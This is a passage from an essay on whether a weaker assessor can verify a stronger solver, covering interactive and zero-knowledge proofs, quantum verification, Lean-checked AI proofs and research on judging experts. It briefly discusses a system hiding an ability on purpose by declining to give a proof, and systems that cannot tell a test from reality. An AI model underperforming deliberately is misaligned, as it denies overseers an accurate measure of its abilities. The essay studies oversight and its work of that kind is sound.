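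Beane and colleagues also made a large assumption about the method, which is that the simulators used the technique that needs the least computation. They admit that physicists today routinely use better ones that remove most of the traces. They still thought the simulation could always be discovered in principle, because a simulator with finite resources can't make the grid spacing zero. Bostrom replies that simulators would have no reason to cover the universe with a uniform grid. They could fill in details only where somebody was looking, and if someone noticed a mistake, they could edit that person's memory or restart from a saved point.

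Finding the cubic pattern would be far more informative than not finding it, though it would not quite prove a simulation. Beane and colleagues mention that a background field with a preferred direction could also make space look different in different directions. Space might also have a grain that nobody programmed. A message from the simulators would be harder to explain without a simulation.

The extreme case is a perfect simulation, an idea that *Universe creation on a computer* attributes to the physicist Frank Tipler. It reproduces every property of every object in our universe, including the people, who think about their own existence just as we do. By definition, nothing in their experience could be evidence that they are not in a simulation. Greater intelligence wouldn't help them tell, because there is no difference to detect.

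Some people conclude that the question is unscientific. Scientific American's *Stop Asking If the Universe Is a Computer Simulation* argues that there is no objective way to test it. Bostrom answers that indirect evidence still counts. If we discovered a danger that destroys nearly every civilisation before it can build powerful enough computers, we should think it less likely that we are simulated. An observer can collect this kind of evidence from the inside without ever seeing the computer.

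### What a simulation would cost

Other researchers have tried to rule simulations out. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, started from the physical cost of computing. Physics limits how much information fits into a region of space and sets a minimum energy for erasing each bit. Vazza applied both limits to three possible simulations:

| What the simulator computes | Bits to store | Minimum energy to store them | For comparison |
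|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe in full detail | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ joules | About 3 × 10³⁰ times the energy the visible universe contains |
| The Earth in full detail | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 3 × 10⁵² joules | About half the energy in the mass of 330,000 Suns |
| The Earth in reduced detail | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4 × 10²⁸ joules | What the Sun gives out in two minutes |

The last version is just detailed enough to account for neutrinos, particles that detectors have recorded after they passed through the planet. An advanced civilisation might be able to store it, but Vazza calculated that even a black hole, used as the fastest computer that physics allows, would need geological ages to simulate one second.

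That is a strong result about complete simulations run in a universe like ours. But Bostrom argues that simulators need to provide only what the people inside will notice. Edge and Brown (2026) published a reply in the same journal. Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, their own account of that reply, makes a comparison with a video game, which draws a wall without computing its molecules. They also cite an estimate that a person's behaviour reflects only about 10 bits of information a second. At that rate, eight billion people would need fewer than 10¹¹ bits a second in total, compared with Vazza's 10⁵¹.

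The comparison understates the simulators' task because it leaves out the work of deciding what those bits should be. Vazza argues that a world that many people share and experiment in has to be consistent, and that keeping it consistent soon requires a detailed model of the planet. Bostrom's original paper made a related exception for devices that depend on microscopic events and produce results people can check. Neither side has calculated how much computation a simulation that takes clever shortcuts would need. It seems the amount would rise as the people inside became better at checking, so it would depend partly on their intelligence.

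Vazza also concedes that a universe with very different constants of nature could run the reduced version of the Earth, and that we can't test what a universe with entirely different laws could do. He suggests that conscious characters in the 1980s video game *Pac-Man* might discover that their world was grainy and even guess that it was a simulation. They still wouldn't guess that our world has gravity or a third dimension, because their evidence would be too poor even if they had the minds of great physicists.

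### Proofs about simulations

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) used logic to reach an even stronger conclusion, that the universe can't be a simulation. Gödel showed that if a computer can list a consistent set of axioms, and those axioms are rich enough for arithmetic, then some true statements can't be proved from them. Faizal and colleagues argue that a computable theory of physics would therefore miss some physical truths, such as the exact state of a particular black hole. A simulation can only carry out computations, so by their argument it would miss those truths too.

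Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, answers with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a few fixed rules. No procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. But any laptop can run the game, because working out the next step never requires knowing this. Faizal and colleagues' argument would succeed if nature had to solve an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next, but nobody has shown that it does. Redden's objection seems right, and Rule 110, the row of black and white cells, illustrates it equally well.

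In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) assumed, as he says physicists commonly do, that a computer with enough memory could in principle calculate in advance anything we can measure. If so, no experiment can rule out that our measurements are the output of a program. Wolpert doesn't claim that the assumption is true of our universe, only that this conclusion follows from it.

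He then proved that if a universe obeys the assumption and can contain a general-purpose computer, that computer can simulate the entire universe, including itself. It avoids the apparent regress in much the same way as a program that prints its own code. The simulation runs more slowly than the universe around it, so you could watch an earlier version of yourself working on the same simulation. But no experiment would reveal the delay to the person inside the simulation.

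Wolpert's version separates being outside the simulation from being more intelligent. The person inside and the person outside are identical in every respect, including intelligence, yet the one inside still can't detect the computer. In the popular version, the simulators are both outside and vastly more intelligent, so it is easy to attribute their advantage to their intelligence.

Conversely, a mediocre programmer could hide the simulation from a simulated genius if he could delete the memories of anyone who noticed a fault. His small daughter, looking over his shoulder at the screen, would know at once that the genius was in a simulation.

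### Measuring something that contains you

Two sets of theorems make precise the disadvantage of observing a system from inside. The physicist Thomas Breuer proved in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) that an observer inside a system can't distinguish all of the system's present states. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance affects how the system changes.

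Suppose, for example, that an observer and their notebook can together be in 1,000 different states, and that everything else in the room can be in 30. If the two vary independently, the whole room has 30,000 states. Many of these must therefore leave the observer and notebook in exactly the same state. The observer has only the contents of their head and notebook to go on, so they can't tell such states of the room apart, which is how *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012) states Breuer's theorem.

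If the observer gets a better brain and a thicker notebook, with a million possible states, the room that contains it has 30 million states, and the observer is still short by a factor of 30. Any increase in the observer's states multiplies the room's states by the same factor. Hayek's limit on explaining a brain covered other people's brains as well as one's own, but Breuer's applies only to a system that includes the observer. Even the first observer, with 1,000 states, has more than enough to record which of 30 states the rest of the room is in.

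In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved similar limits on prediction, observation and memory, treating anything that does these jobs as a physical device within the universe it is trying to learn about. For example, a machine that can answer only "yes" or "no" cannot correctly say whether its next answer will be "no". Either answer would be wrong, however fast its processor. But a child who has noticed that the machine always says "yes" can answer the question correctly.

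Wolpert also showed that no universe can contain more than one "strong" inference device, the counterpart of a computer that can imitate any other. This doesn't imply that the one device is a supreme intelligence, because this kind of conflict between devices can arise whatever their ability. If one machine must give the same answer as a second, while the second must give the opposite answer to the first, at least one will fail, however much computing power they have.

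### An assessor on the outside

Neither Breuer's theorem nor the question about the next "no" prevents an examiner from marking a child's test. The examiner and the child are separate systems, and the examiner isn't trying to record their combined state. She only needs to distinguish the answers that earn marks from those that don't, not every state of the child.

If anything, someone who tests a computer program is in the simulator's position, and the program may be unable to tell a test from the rest of its world. The tester can save the program's state, run it again with one word of the question changed, or compare a thousand copies that started out identical. Bostrom's simulators could use such powers to hide their work from people who might be very intelligent, and testers can use them to study a program that might be more intelligent than they are.

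The separation can break down when the system reacts to the assessor. A student who has studied an examiner's old papers may revise only the topics she usually sets. To predict how he will do, she then has to predict her own questions, and if he is also trying to guess them, they can end up like the machines that must match and mismatch each other. She can avoid much of this without being cleverer than the student, by drawing the questions at random or letting a colleague set them.

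The fish's difficulty applies more fully, because an assessor can be outside one system and still have no others to compare it with. A test written for adults contains no questions about whether a cup still exists when it is covered by a box, because every adult would get them right and they wouldn't help to rank anyone. An assessor who had tested only adults might therefore never think to check for this ability, and would miss its absence in a machine that did well on everything else. The same assessor could overlook an ability that no adult has, because nobody they tested had ever shown it. To find such gaps, the assessor needs to compare adults with other kinds of systems, such as infants, animals or machines, much as Périer needed a tube on the mountain as well as one in the convent.

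## When can a weaker checker test a stronger solver?

Factoring is a counterexample to the argument's second premise, that an assessor can't tell a system's better performances from its worse ones without understanding what the system does. Suppose you want two whole numbers, both larger than 1, that multiply to give 8051. You could divide 8051 by one prime number after another, and you would succeed on the 23rd, which is 83. But if somebody gives you 83 and 97, you need only one multiplication to check them.

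You can check someone's factors of 8051 by multiplying them, without knowing how they found them. They may have tried dividing by each prime in turn, or noticed that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The second method is cleverer, but your check is the same either way. You could also find out who is best at factoring by timing several people on a page of such numbers, again without knowing their methods.

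Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Can this Sudoku grid be completed?" belongs to NP because a completed grid proves that the answer is yes.

许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, explains 3-SAT, the best-known NP question, with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule gives a position for each of three switches, and you satisfy it by putting at least one of them in its given position. The question is whether any setting of the whole row satisfies every rule. Each extra switch doubles the number of possible settings, but you can check a proposed setting by going through the list once.

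In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of switches. An OpenAI model disproved this in October 2026 by finding a faster method. So the gap between finding an answer and checking it can shrink as people or machines discover better methods. The model's method doesn't help with every NP question, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For example, the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem (finding short routes through a set of cities) still take roughly twice as long for each extra city.

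Problems in NP are guaranteed to have a short proof only when the answer is yes. A solver can prove that there is a route shorter than 5,000 km through 50 cities by producing one. But if it claims that no shorter route exists, there may be no short proof. You could still rank two solvers by the lengths of their routes, without knowing how close either came to the shortest possible.

### The colour-blind tester

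Maino's *Zero-knowledge Proofs* describes a test in which the assessor can't perceive what the test is about, whereas someone checking a factoring problem can at least understand the answer. The assessor, Alice, can't tell red from green. She has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green.

Alice shows the friend a ball in each hand. Then she puts the balls behind her back and tosses a coin where the friend can't see it. She swaps the balls if the coin lands heads and otherwise leaves them where they were. She holds them up again and asks the friend whether she swapped them.

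A friend who sees the difference will be right every time. If the friend can't see it either, nothing in view depends on the coin, so any answer has a 50% chance of being right. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, so after 20 right answers Alice can be confident that the friend has an ability she lacks.

Alice can mark the answers because her private record of the tosses shows whether she swapped the balls, even though they look the same to her either way. In the echo test, the assessor had only their own hearing to go on. The record also has to be unpredictable, because if Alice swapped the balls every other time, a friend who saw no difference might work out the pattern.

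The test also works for imperfect abilities, because a guesser will get at least 18 out of 20 right only about once in 5,000 attempts. Alice could dim the lights and rank several friends by their scores, even though she would do no better than chance herself in any light.

Alice has to be careful about what the score means. In Columbia University's *Zero Knowledge Proof in a Nutshell*, the test is meant to prove that the person answering is not colour-blind and knows which ball is which colour. The swaps alone prove only that the person can tell the balls apart. Her friend could pass by spotting a scratch on one ball, or while calling the red ball green. Alice could make it less likely that a scratch explains the score by using several new pairs of balls. She would need independent information to test the colour names, as in a version that Weizmann Institute's *Showing without Telling* attributes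 to the computer scientist Oded Goldreich. It uses cards with the names of their colours written on the back, and the tester shows the front of a card and asks for its colour. If someone else with normal sight wrote the labels, this tests the names too.

After the test, Alice still can't tell which ball is red. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof, because it convinces her of a claim without giving her any other information. Lecture notes from MIT give the example of proving that a particular 60-digit number has a prime factor ending in 7, without revealing anything else about its factors. Premise 2 is therefore false as a general rule, since Alice needs to understand why a guesser would fail her test but not how her friend sees colours.

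### Interactive proofs

Alice's test is an interactive proof, in which a solver tries to convince a checker that a claim is true by answering the checker's questions. The checker has limited computing power but can toss coins. The solver may have unlimited power and may lie. An honest solver must be able to convince the checker of any true claim, and no solver can have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

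In the 1980s Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson used this approach on a problem about graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if you can turn one into the other by moving the dots without cutting any lines. Six dots joined in a ring are not isomorphic to six dots joined in two triangles, although both graphs have six lines and every dot has two neighbours. In larger graphs the difference can be much harder to spot.

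If two graphs are isomorphic, a solver can prove it by showing which dots correspond. If they aren't, the solver can convince the checker without ruling out every possible arrangement, of which there are more than 10¹⁵⁷ for 100 dots. The checker tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, relabels and rearranges its dots at random, and asks which graph the result came from. A strong enough solver can always tell if the graphs differ, but can only guess if they are isomorphic, because the scrambled copy could equally well have come from either. As with the balls, 20 right answers make luck very unlikely, and the checker only has to scramble a drawing and remember the coin toss.

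In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that the questions with interactive proofs of this kind are exactly those a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take longer than the age of the universe. Under this theorem, known as IP = PSPACE, they include whether the first player can force a win in many board games, on a board of any size, as long as the rules limit games to a reasonable number of moves. A club player can check a forced mate in six by going through the replies. A forced win in 100 moves has far too many replies to check this way, but in principle a stronger player could still prove that the win exists by answering a manageable number of random questions.

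The proof turns questions into algebra. Suppose at least one of two switches, *x* and *y*, must be on, and let 1 mean on and 0 mean off. The expression *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 if a setting satisfies this rule and 0 if it doesn't, so adding it up over all four settings counts the settings that work. The correct count is three, but suppose the solver claims four.

The checker asks the solver for a formula, in terms of *x* alone, for the total over both values of *y*. The correct formula is *x* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To support its false total of 4, the solver has to send a different formula, such as 2*x* + 1, whose values add up to 4. The checker then picks a random number, say 57. The solver's formula gives 115, but substituting 57 for *x* in the original expression and adding up over *y* gives 58, so the checker knows the solver lied. Two different straight lines cross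 at most once, so the lie goes undetected only if the checker happens to pick the value of *x* where they cross.

With two switches, this takes longer than counting. With 100 switches there are more than 10³⁰ settings, but the checker needs only 100 rounds, one per switch, and one calculation with the original expression at the end. Longer rules produce curves instead of straight lines, which can meet more than once but only a limited number of times. Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this method for counting, and Shamir extended it to everything in PSPACE.

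The theorem is strong evidence against the assessor claim, because its protection against false claims doesn't weaken as the solver becomes more intelligent. The checker must still do its own arithmetic correctly and toss coins that the solver can't predict. The test is also demanding for an honest solver, which must be able to calculate whatever the checker asks for. A grandmaster may know from experience that a position is winning but be unable to supply any of the formulas. Failing such a test therefore proves little about a system, even though passing it proves a lot.

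### Checking a quantum computer

If a quantum computer factors 8051, an ordinary computer can check the answer with one multiplication. The answers to other quantum computations can't be checked so simply. In 2004 Daniel Gottesman asked whether an ordinary computer could verify any result that a quantum computer can reach in a reasonable time. Mahadev (2018) proved in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* that it can, if one assumption about cryptography is true.

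A quantum computer stores information in qubits. There are two basic ways to read a qubit. Each gives a 0 or a 1 and destroys the information the other would have given. Researchers already knew that a checker could verify a result if it could trust such readings. It would turn the computation into a list of conditions, like the rules about switches, request qubits that nearly meet them all, and read the qubits to check. But an ordinary computer can't handle qubits, so the quantum computer has to take the readings itself, and it might report false ones.

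Mahadev's solution uses a function that gives the same output for two different inputs, as squaring does for 7 and −7. With squaring, anyone who knows one input can work out the other. With Mahadev's function, it's practically impossible to find both without a secret key, which only the checker has. In outline, it works like this:

1. The quantum computer links a qubit to a pair of inputs that share an output, and sends the checker the output. It can hold the two inputs in combination but can read only one of them. The checker can use its key to find both.
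2. The checker chooses at random between a test and a real reading.
3. In a test, the quantum computer has to report one of the inputs, and the checker confirms that it gives the output sent earlier.
4. In a real reading, the quantum computer's report is scrambled, and only someone who knows both inputs can unscramble it.

The quantum computer can't determine which report would support a false result, just as Alice's friend can't see how the coin landed. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier* (2019) notes that a cheating machine can still pass a single run with a probability of up to 3/4. Requiring it to pass about 50 runs in succession would reduce that probability to less than one in a million. The ordinary computer's work also grows with the length of the quantum computation, so it has to be reasonably powerful itself.

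Mahadev's protocol assumes that quantum computers can't quickly solve a problem called learning with errors, which involves solving many equations after someone has added a small random error to each. Shamir's checker is safe against any solver, but Mahadev's is safe only if the solver can't solve this problem quickly. An assessor who uses Mahadev's protocol to show that a solver has at least a certain level of ability must therefore first assume a limit on what the solver can do.

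That limit might not last. In December, Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, some of which depend on versions of learning with errors. But a system that could solve learning with errors could pass Mahadev's check without doing the computations.

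### When checking is as hard as solving

Many of the best-known demonstrations of quantum computing lack even this kind of check. In random-circuit sampling, a quantum processor runs a random series of operations many times, reading its qubits after each run to produce a string of zeros and ones. Under quantum theory, some strings are more likely than others, and a good processor should produce those more often.

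Researchers use an ordinary computer to calculate how likely each string the quantum processor produced should have been. They average these probabilities, multiply the average by the number of possible strings and subtract 1. A perfect processor scores about 1, and one that produces strings completely at random scores about 0. Counting how often each string appears wouldn't work for Google's 2019 experiment, because its 53 qubits have about 9 × 10¹⁵ possible strings, so even a million results would probably all be different.

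Calculating the probabilities is the hard part. According to *Quantum Advantage* (2026), Google's team projected that checking its most complex circuits in this way would take millions of years. Better methods have since greatly reduced the computation needed, but quantum processors have improved too. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) estimates that each probability in recent experiments on IBM machines would take about 10²⁷ operations, or about 30 years on a computer doing 10¹⁸ operations a second.

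Researchers therefore estimate the score indirectly, often by extrapolating from circuits easy enough to simulate. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026) states that if no ordinary computer can simulate a circuit, none can check its output either. This is close to what the assessor claim predicts, since checking the output directly would require an ordinary computer powerful enough to do the quantum computer's job.

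But a second, equally good quantum computer probably wouldn't solve the problem. *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (2025) reports that researchers believe even a quantum computer can't check these samples efficiently. The main obstacle is that the task's output is hard to check, which *Classical Verification of Quantum Advantage via Clifford Obfuscation* (2026) attributes to the lack of structure in random circuits. The paper proposes adding a hidden structure that an ordinary computer can use to check the results. The assessor would then have a private advantage again, as long as nobody else could find that structure.

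### Proofs checked by machine

In 2026, AI systems have produced many mathematical results that people had failed to find, and some are as easy to check as a factorisation. The Jacobian conjecture of 1939 was about formulas that turn one set of numbers into another. It held that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, you can always recover the original numbers from the results. In July, Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample he had found with Anthropic's Fable 5. The counterexample is 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*.

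Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* prints the formulas. If we write *t* for 1 + *xy*, they turn *x*, *y* and *z* into these three numbers:

- *t*³*z* + *y*²*t*(3*t* + 1)
- *y* + 3*xt*²*z* + 3*xy*²(3*t* + 1)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

If you start with either 1, −1 and 5 or 0, 2 and −16, you get 0, 2 and 0, so you can't tell from the results which numbers you started with. You then only have to check that the determinant is always the same, which takes some calculus and patience. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* gives its value as −2.

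Most important results are too long for a social media post, but mathematicians can ask for a proof written in a language such as Lean, with every step spelled out in enough detail for a computer to check. The program that checks the proof is fairly small and doesn't need to be able to find proofs itself. People can trust it without trusting the person or AI that wrote the proof.

The disproof of the Hirsch conjecture is a good example. In the 1950s Warren Hirsch conjectured that on a shape with *n* flat faces in *d* dimensions, you can get from any corner to any other by following at most *n* − *d* edges. A cube has six faces in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, though it exceeded the limit by only about 5%. Allamigeon, Canu and Strub later checked a counterexample of this kind with a proof-checking program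 called Coq, in *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture* (2023).

Researchers then focused on a weaker version, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which required only that the number of edges grow no faster than some polynomial in *n* and *d*. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalls running an open online project in 2010 to prove or disprove the conjecture. The project didn't succeed, and in February 2026 *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) still called the conjecture the central open problem in the area. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof.

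In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepted the result without looking at the proof, because it came with a Lean certificate. Nobody could check it by drawing the shape and counting edges. Huiberts, citing an AI model, reports that the smallest shape in the construction has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, a number with ten billion billion zeros.

Researchers accepted the result about 3-SAT in much the same way. Fortnow, who had helped to develop the theory of interactive proofs, wrote that he hadn't verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the old conjecture was "toast". The program Lean had checked the proof. Yet 许 reports that Impagliazzo called the first version OpenAI sent him completely unreadable, and the outside experts prepared a clearer one before the release. A program therefore judged the work correct before people understood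 it, which premise 2 implies is impossible.

The checker's understanding matters more when there is no formal proof. OpenAI's announcement *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes how an internal model settled an old question of Paul Erdős's about points a fixed distance apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. They had to follow the argument, but that can be much easier than finding it.

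A correct proof establishes a lower bound on the system's ability, but checking it in Lean doesn't show how high that bound is, since Lean would also accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 4. We know the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was hard because capable people had worked on it for years without success.

### What the assessor still has to get right

A checker can certify a correct answer to a question the assessor didn't mean to ask. Suppose you ask a system to prove that 8051 is the product of two whole numbers, but forget to say that both must be larger than 1. It can answer 1 × 8051, and the check will succeed. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes the same point about formal proofs, where people still need to read the statement that the machine has checked. With a checker, the assessor has to understand the question instead of the solution.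 That is usually easier, but stating a question about advanced geometry correctly in Lean takes considerable expertise.

The checked statement may also be narrower than the announcement. In December, OpenAI released six papers on spaces that have the overall form of a four-dimensional sphere but differ from the ordinary one in their smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists. This is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the papers also claim there are infinitely many. For OpenAI's earlier results, Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) marks which groups have a Lean proof and repeats the company's warning that some of the others "could have issues".

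The system also has to cooperate. If Alice's friend guesses on purpose, the friend will look colour-blind. But 20 wrong answers in a row would reveal the ability as clearly as 20 right ones, so the friend has to be right about half the time to hide it. Hiding the ability to prove a theorem is easier, since the system can just decline to give the proof.

A correct answer also doesn't prove who found it. Someone could look up the factors of 8051, and an AI system could repeat a proof from its training data or get a crucial idea from the person using it. To measure the system's own ability, an assessor has to use new questions and know what help the system had. Each toss of Alice's coin creates a new question whose answer nobody could have known beforehand.

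### Tasks without a check

Many things we would want from a very intelligent system can't be confirmed by anything like a multiplication or a Lean proof. A historian can check the dates in a new account of the causes of the First World War, but no calculation will show whether it gives each cause the right weight. A town can't confirm that a plan for the next 50 years is better than the ones it rejected. An essay on ethics can be free of factual errors and still be wrong. For some questions of this kind, researchers have tried having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge.

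*The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* proposes that a quantum computation must be verifiable to be useful. That rule may be sensible for quantum computing, but it would be far too strict for advice. A good doctor's recommendation to operate is useful even though nobody finds out what would have happened to a patient who recovers if the doctor hadn't operated.

An assessor who can't follow a solver's reasoning can sometimes test the solver by its results across many cases. A hospital could toss a coin to decide which of two advisers each patient gets, then count how many of each adviser's patients recover. With enough patients, it would learn which adviser does better. A country deciding whether to adopt a new constitution can't do this, because it has only one case and may wait decades for the result.

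## Can people recognise ability greater than their own?

When nobody can check an answer in time, people usually have to choose someone more knowledgeable to ask. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates argues that people can't choose well unless they already know the subject.

Socrates and Critias are discussing a supposed "science of science", a general ability to tell knowledge from ignorance. Socrates asks whether someone with only this ability could tell a doctor from an impostor, and concludes that he couldn't. Medicine is about health and disease, so to test a doctor you have to ask about those and judge whether what he says is true and what he does is right. Only another doctor can do that. So people can recognise experts in their own trade, "as craftsmen usually can", but not in other trades.

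This is an early version of premise 2, that an assessor must understand what a system does. It requires less than the assessor claim, because Socrates' examiner must be a doctor but needn't be a better one than the man he examines. It is also more about knowledge than intelligence, since a quack who wouldn't fool a dull apothecary might still fool a brilliant general.

The weak step is the claim that only a doctor can judge whether a treatment was right. Without knowing any medicine, families in Athens could have assigned patients to two healers by lot and counted the recoveries, like the hospital with its two advisers.

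### Four kinds of evidence and their problems

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman took up Socrates' question by asking how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. His novice has no usable opinions about the subject and can't become an expert before having to decide. Goldman considered five kinds of evidence the novice could use, and four of them have serious problems.

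The novice could listen to the experts argue. Much of what they say will be "esoteric", meaning the novice can't tell whether it is true. The novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which Goldman counts as some evidence of greater expertise. But people can learn to sound as if they have an answer to everything. Goldman cites Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's manner is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as they do in trials.

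Counting how many other experts agree with each side is also less informative than it seems. Suppose an expert is right about yes-or-no questions 80% of the time, and you have no idea of the answer beforehand. When she says yes, you should be 80% sure she is right. If a second, equally good expert independently reaches the same answer, you should be about 94% sure. But if the second expert always repeats the first one's answer, he would have agreed whether or not she was right, so you should still be only 80% sure, even if a thousand others repeat her answer too.

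Goldman proves that this holds even if the second expert sometimes copies the first, as long as he does so equally often when she is right and when she is wrong. A scientist who looks hard for mistakes in a colleague's argument before accepting it isn't completely independent, but his agreement still gives you some further reason to believe the argument, because he might have found a mistake if there had been one.

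Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One difficulty is that followers choose whom to follow. If students choose an astronomer because her predictions come true, the size of her class is evidence that she is good, even if the students then repeat everything she tells them.

Anyone who relies on qualifications to recognise ability is mostly relying on the judgement of the people who award them. According to Goldman, those people check that a student has mastered the methods and accepts the facts that they themselves consider basic. If the whole field is mistaken, as astrology is, its diplomas and references will go to people who share the mistake.

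The novice can also find out who gains from each answer. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Anyone can look up who paid for a study without understanding the drug. But both experts may have something to gain, or everyone in their field may share a bias, and an unbiased expert can still be incompetent.

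### The eclipse in Santa Fe

Goldman thinks the fifth kind of evidence, an expert's past record, may be the best. But it seems to face the same obstacle as the others, because a novice with no opinions about a subject can't tell which of an expert's past answers were right.

His solution is to wait until novices can check the predictions themselves. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. If somebody repeatedly makes correct predictions of this kind, long before other people can check them, a novice can infer that she has a special way of knowing such things without having to learn what it is.

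You can judge repairs in the same way. You may not know what is wrong with your air conditioning, but you can feel whether the room gets cooler after the engineer leaves. Goldman adds that luck is unlikely to explain a success when there are very many possible answers. A doctor may have tens of thousands of medicines to choose from, and the people who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to pick one series of steps out of an indefinite number.

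This is a good answer to Socrates wherever the novice can see the results, however far ahead the expert is. If one forecaster has been right about 19 of 20 eclipses and another about 12, the novice can rank them without being able to predict any.

As with proofs, a good record is evidence of great ability only if the questions were hard and the answers were the forecaster's own. The novice could judge how hard the questions were by seeing how other people do on them. This again requires no knowledge of astronomy, but it does require many people's answers.

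Goldman admits that novices seldom have the records they need. A juror can't leave the courtroom to find out how often each expert witness has been right before. Goldman suggests that once people have checked the records of a few experts, they can also trust the people those experts train and recommend. This is reasonable, but the evidence gets weaker at each step, because good experts don't always produce good students.

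### Marking a better student's paper

The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested something close to Socrates' conclusion in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They gave 84 Cornell University students a 20-question grammar test. Four to six weeks later, they invited back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter. Each student received five other people's completed tests, without an answer key, and estimated how many answers were right on each. Then the students looked at their own tests again and estimated how they ranked.

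| | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Own average score out of 20 | 9.2 | 16.4 |
| Average correlation between the marks they gave and the true scores | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Average total error over the five papers, in marks | 17.4 | 9.2 |
| Own rank on the test, as estimated before marking | 61st percentile | 70th percentile |
| Own rank on the test, as estimated after marking | 65th percentile | 80th percentile |
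| True rank on the test | 10th percentile | 89th percentile |

A correlation of 1 would mean that a student's marks rose exactly in line with the true scores, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. The stronger students marked more accurately. Their marks were off by an average of about two per paper, compared with about three and a half for the weaker students. The weaker students did not lower their opinion of themselves after reading papers that were mostly better than their own. In a later review chapter, *Dunning Kruger Effect*, Dunning calls this a double burden because the same gaps in people's knowledge lead them into mistakes and stop them noticing when others choose more wisely.

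The top students had underestimated their rank, probably because they assumed that everyone else found the questions as easy as they did. Reading five other students' papers corrected much of this error.

These results support the idea that ability helps an assessor, but not a rule that people can't assess anyone better than themselves, because the weakest students still gave higher marks to better papers more often than not. The experiment was also small, and the difference between the two correlations only just reached statistical significance.

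The weaker students lacked knowledge of grammar, which an answer key would have supplied. In another of Kruger and Dunning's experiments, 140 students took a test of ten logic problems, and half then had about ten minutes of training in solving such problems. The training helped students who had done badly to recognise which of their answers were wrong, though it probably didn't make them more intelligent.

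### Why a perfect paper looks average

Dunning later asked whether people can recognise the very best performers, and described the results in an interview, SmartPlanet's *Q&A*. His team gave people a test of logical reasoning and then showed them other students' papers, which ranged from very bad to perfect. Everybody could identify the student who had got 4 questions out of 20 right. But on average, people thought the student with 20 right answers had got only 12 or 13. Offering them up to $50 for accurate estimates made no difference. Dunning concluded that people agree about who is worst but not about who is best, so genius "hides in plain sight". He didn't say how many people took part.

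Simple arithmetic can produce both results. Without an answer key, a marker is likely to use their own answers as the key. If that marker scored 13 out of 20, about the average student's score on the logic test in Kruger and Dunning's 1999 study, they would give a perfect paper 13, because it matches their answers only on the 13 questions they got right.

If people's mistakes are independent, the student with 4 right answers will have about 2.6 of them on questions the marker also got right. Both will be wrong on about 5.6 questions. If each question has four wrong answers to choose from, they will have picked the same one about 1.4 times. The marker will accept those answers too, which brings the total to about 4, the student's true score.

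On the same assumptions, this marker would give a student with 12 right answers about 8.5 marks and one with 16 about 10.8. The marker gives good papers far too few marks but, on average, puts them in the right order. If this is what happened in Dunning's study, the main problem when students are more able than the marker is that their marks are too low and too close together. The marker may still judge fairly well which of two students is better, even if both are far more able than the marker.

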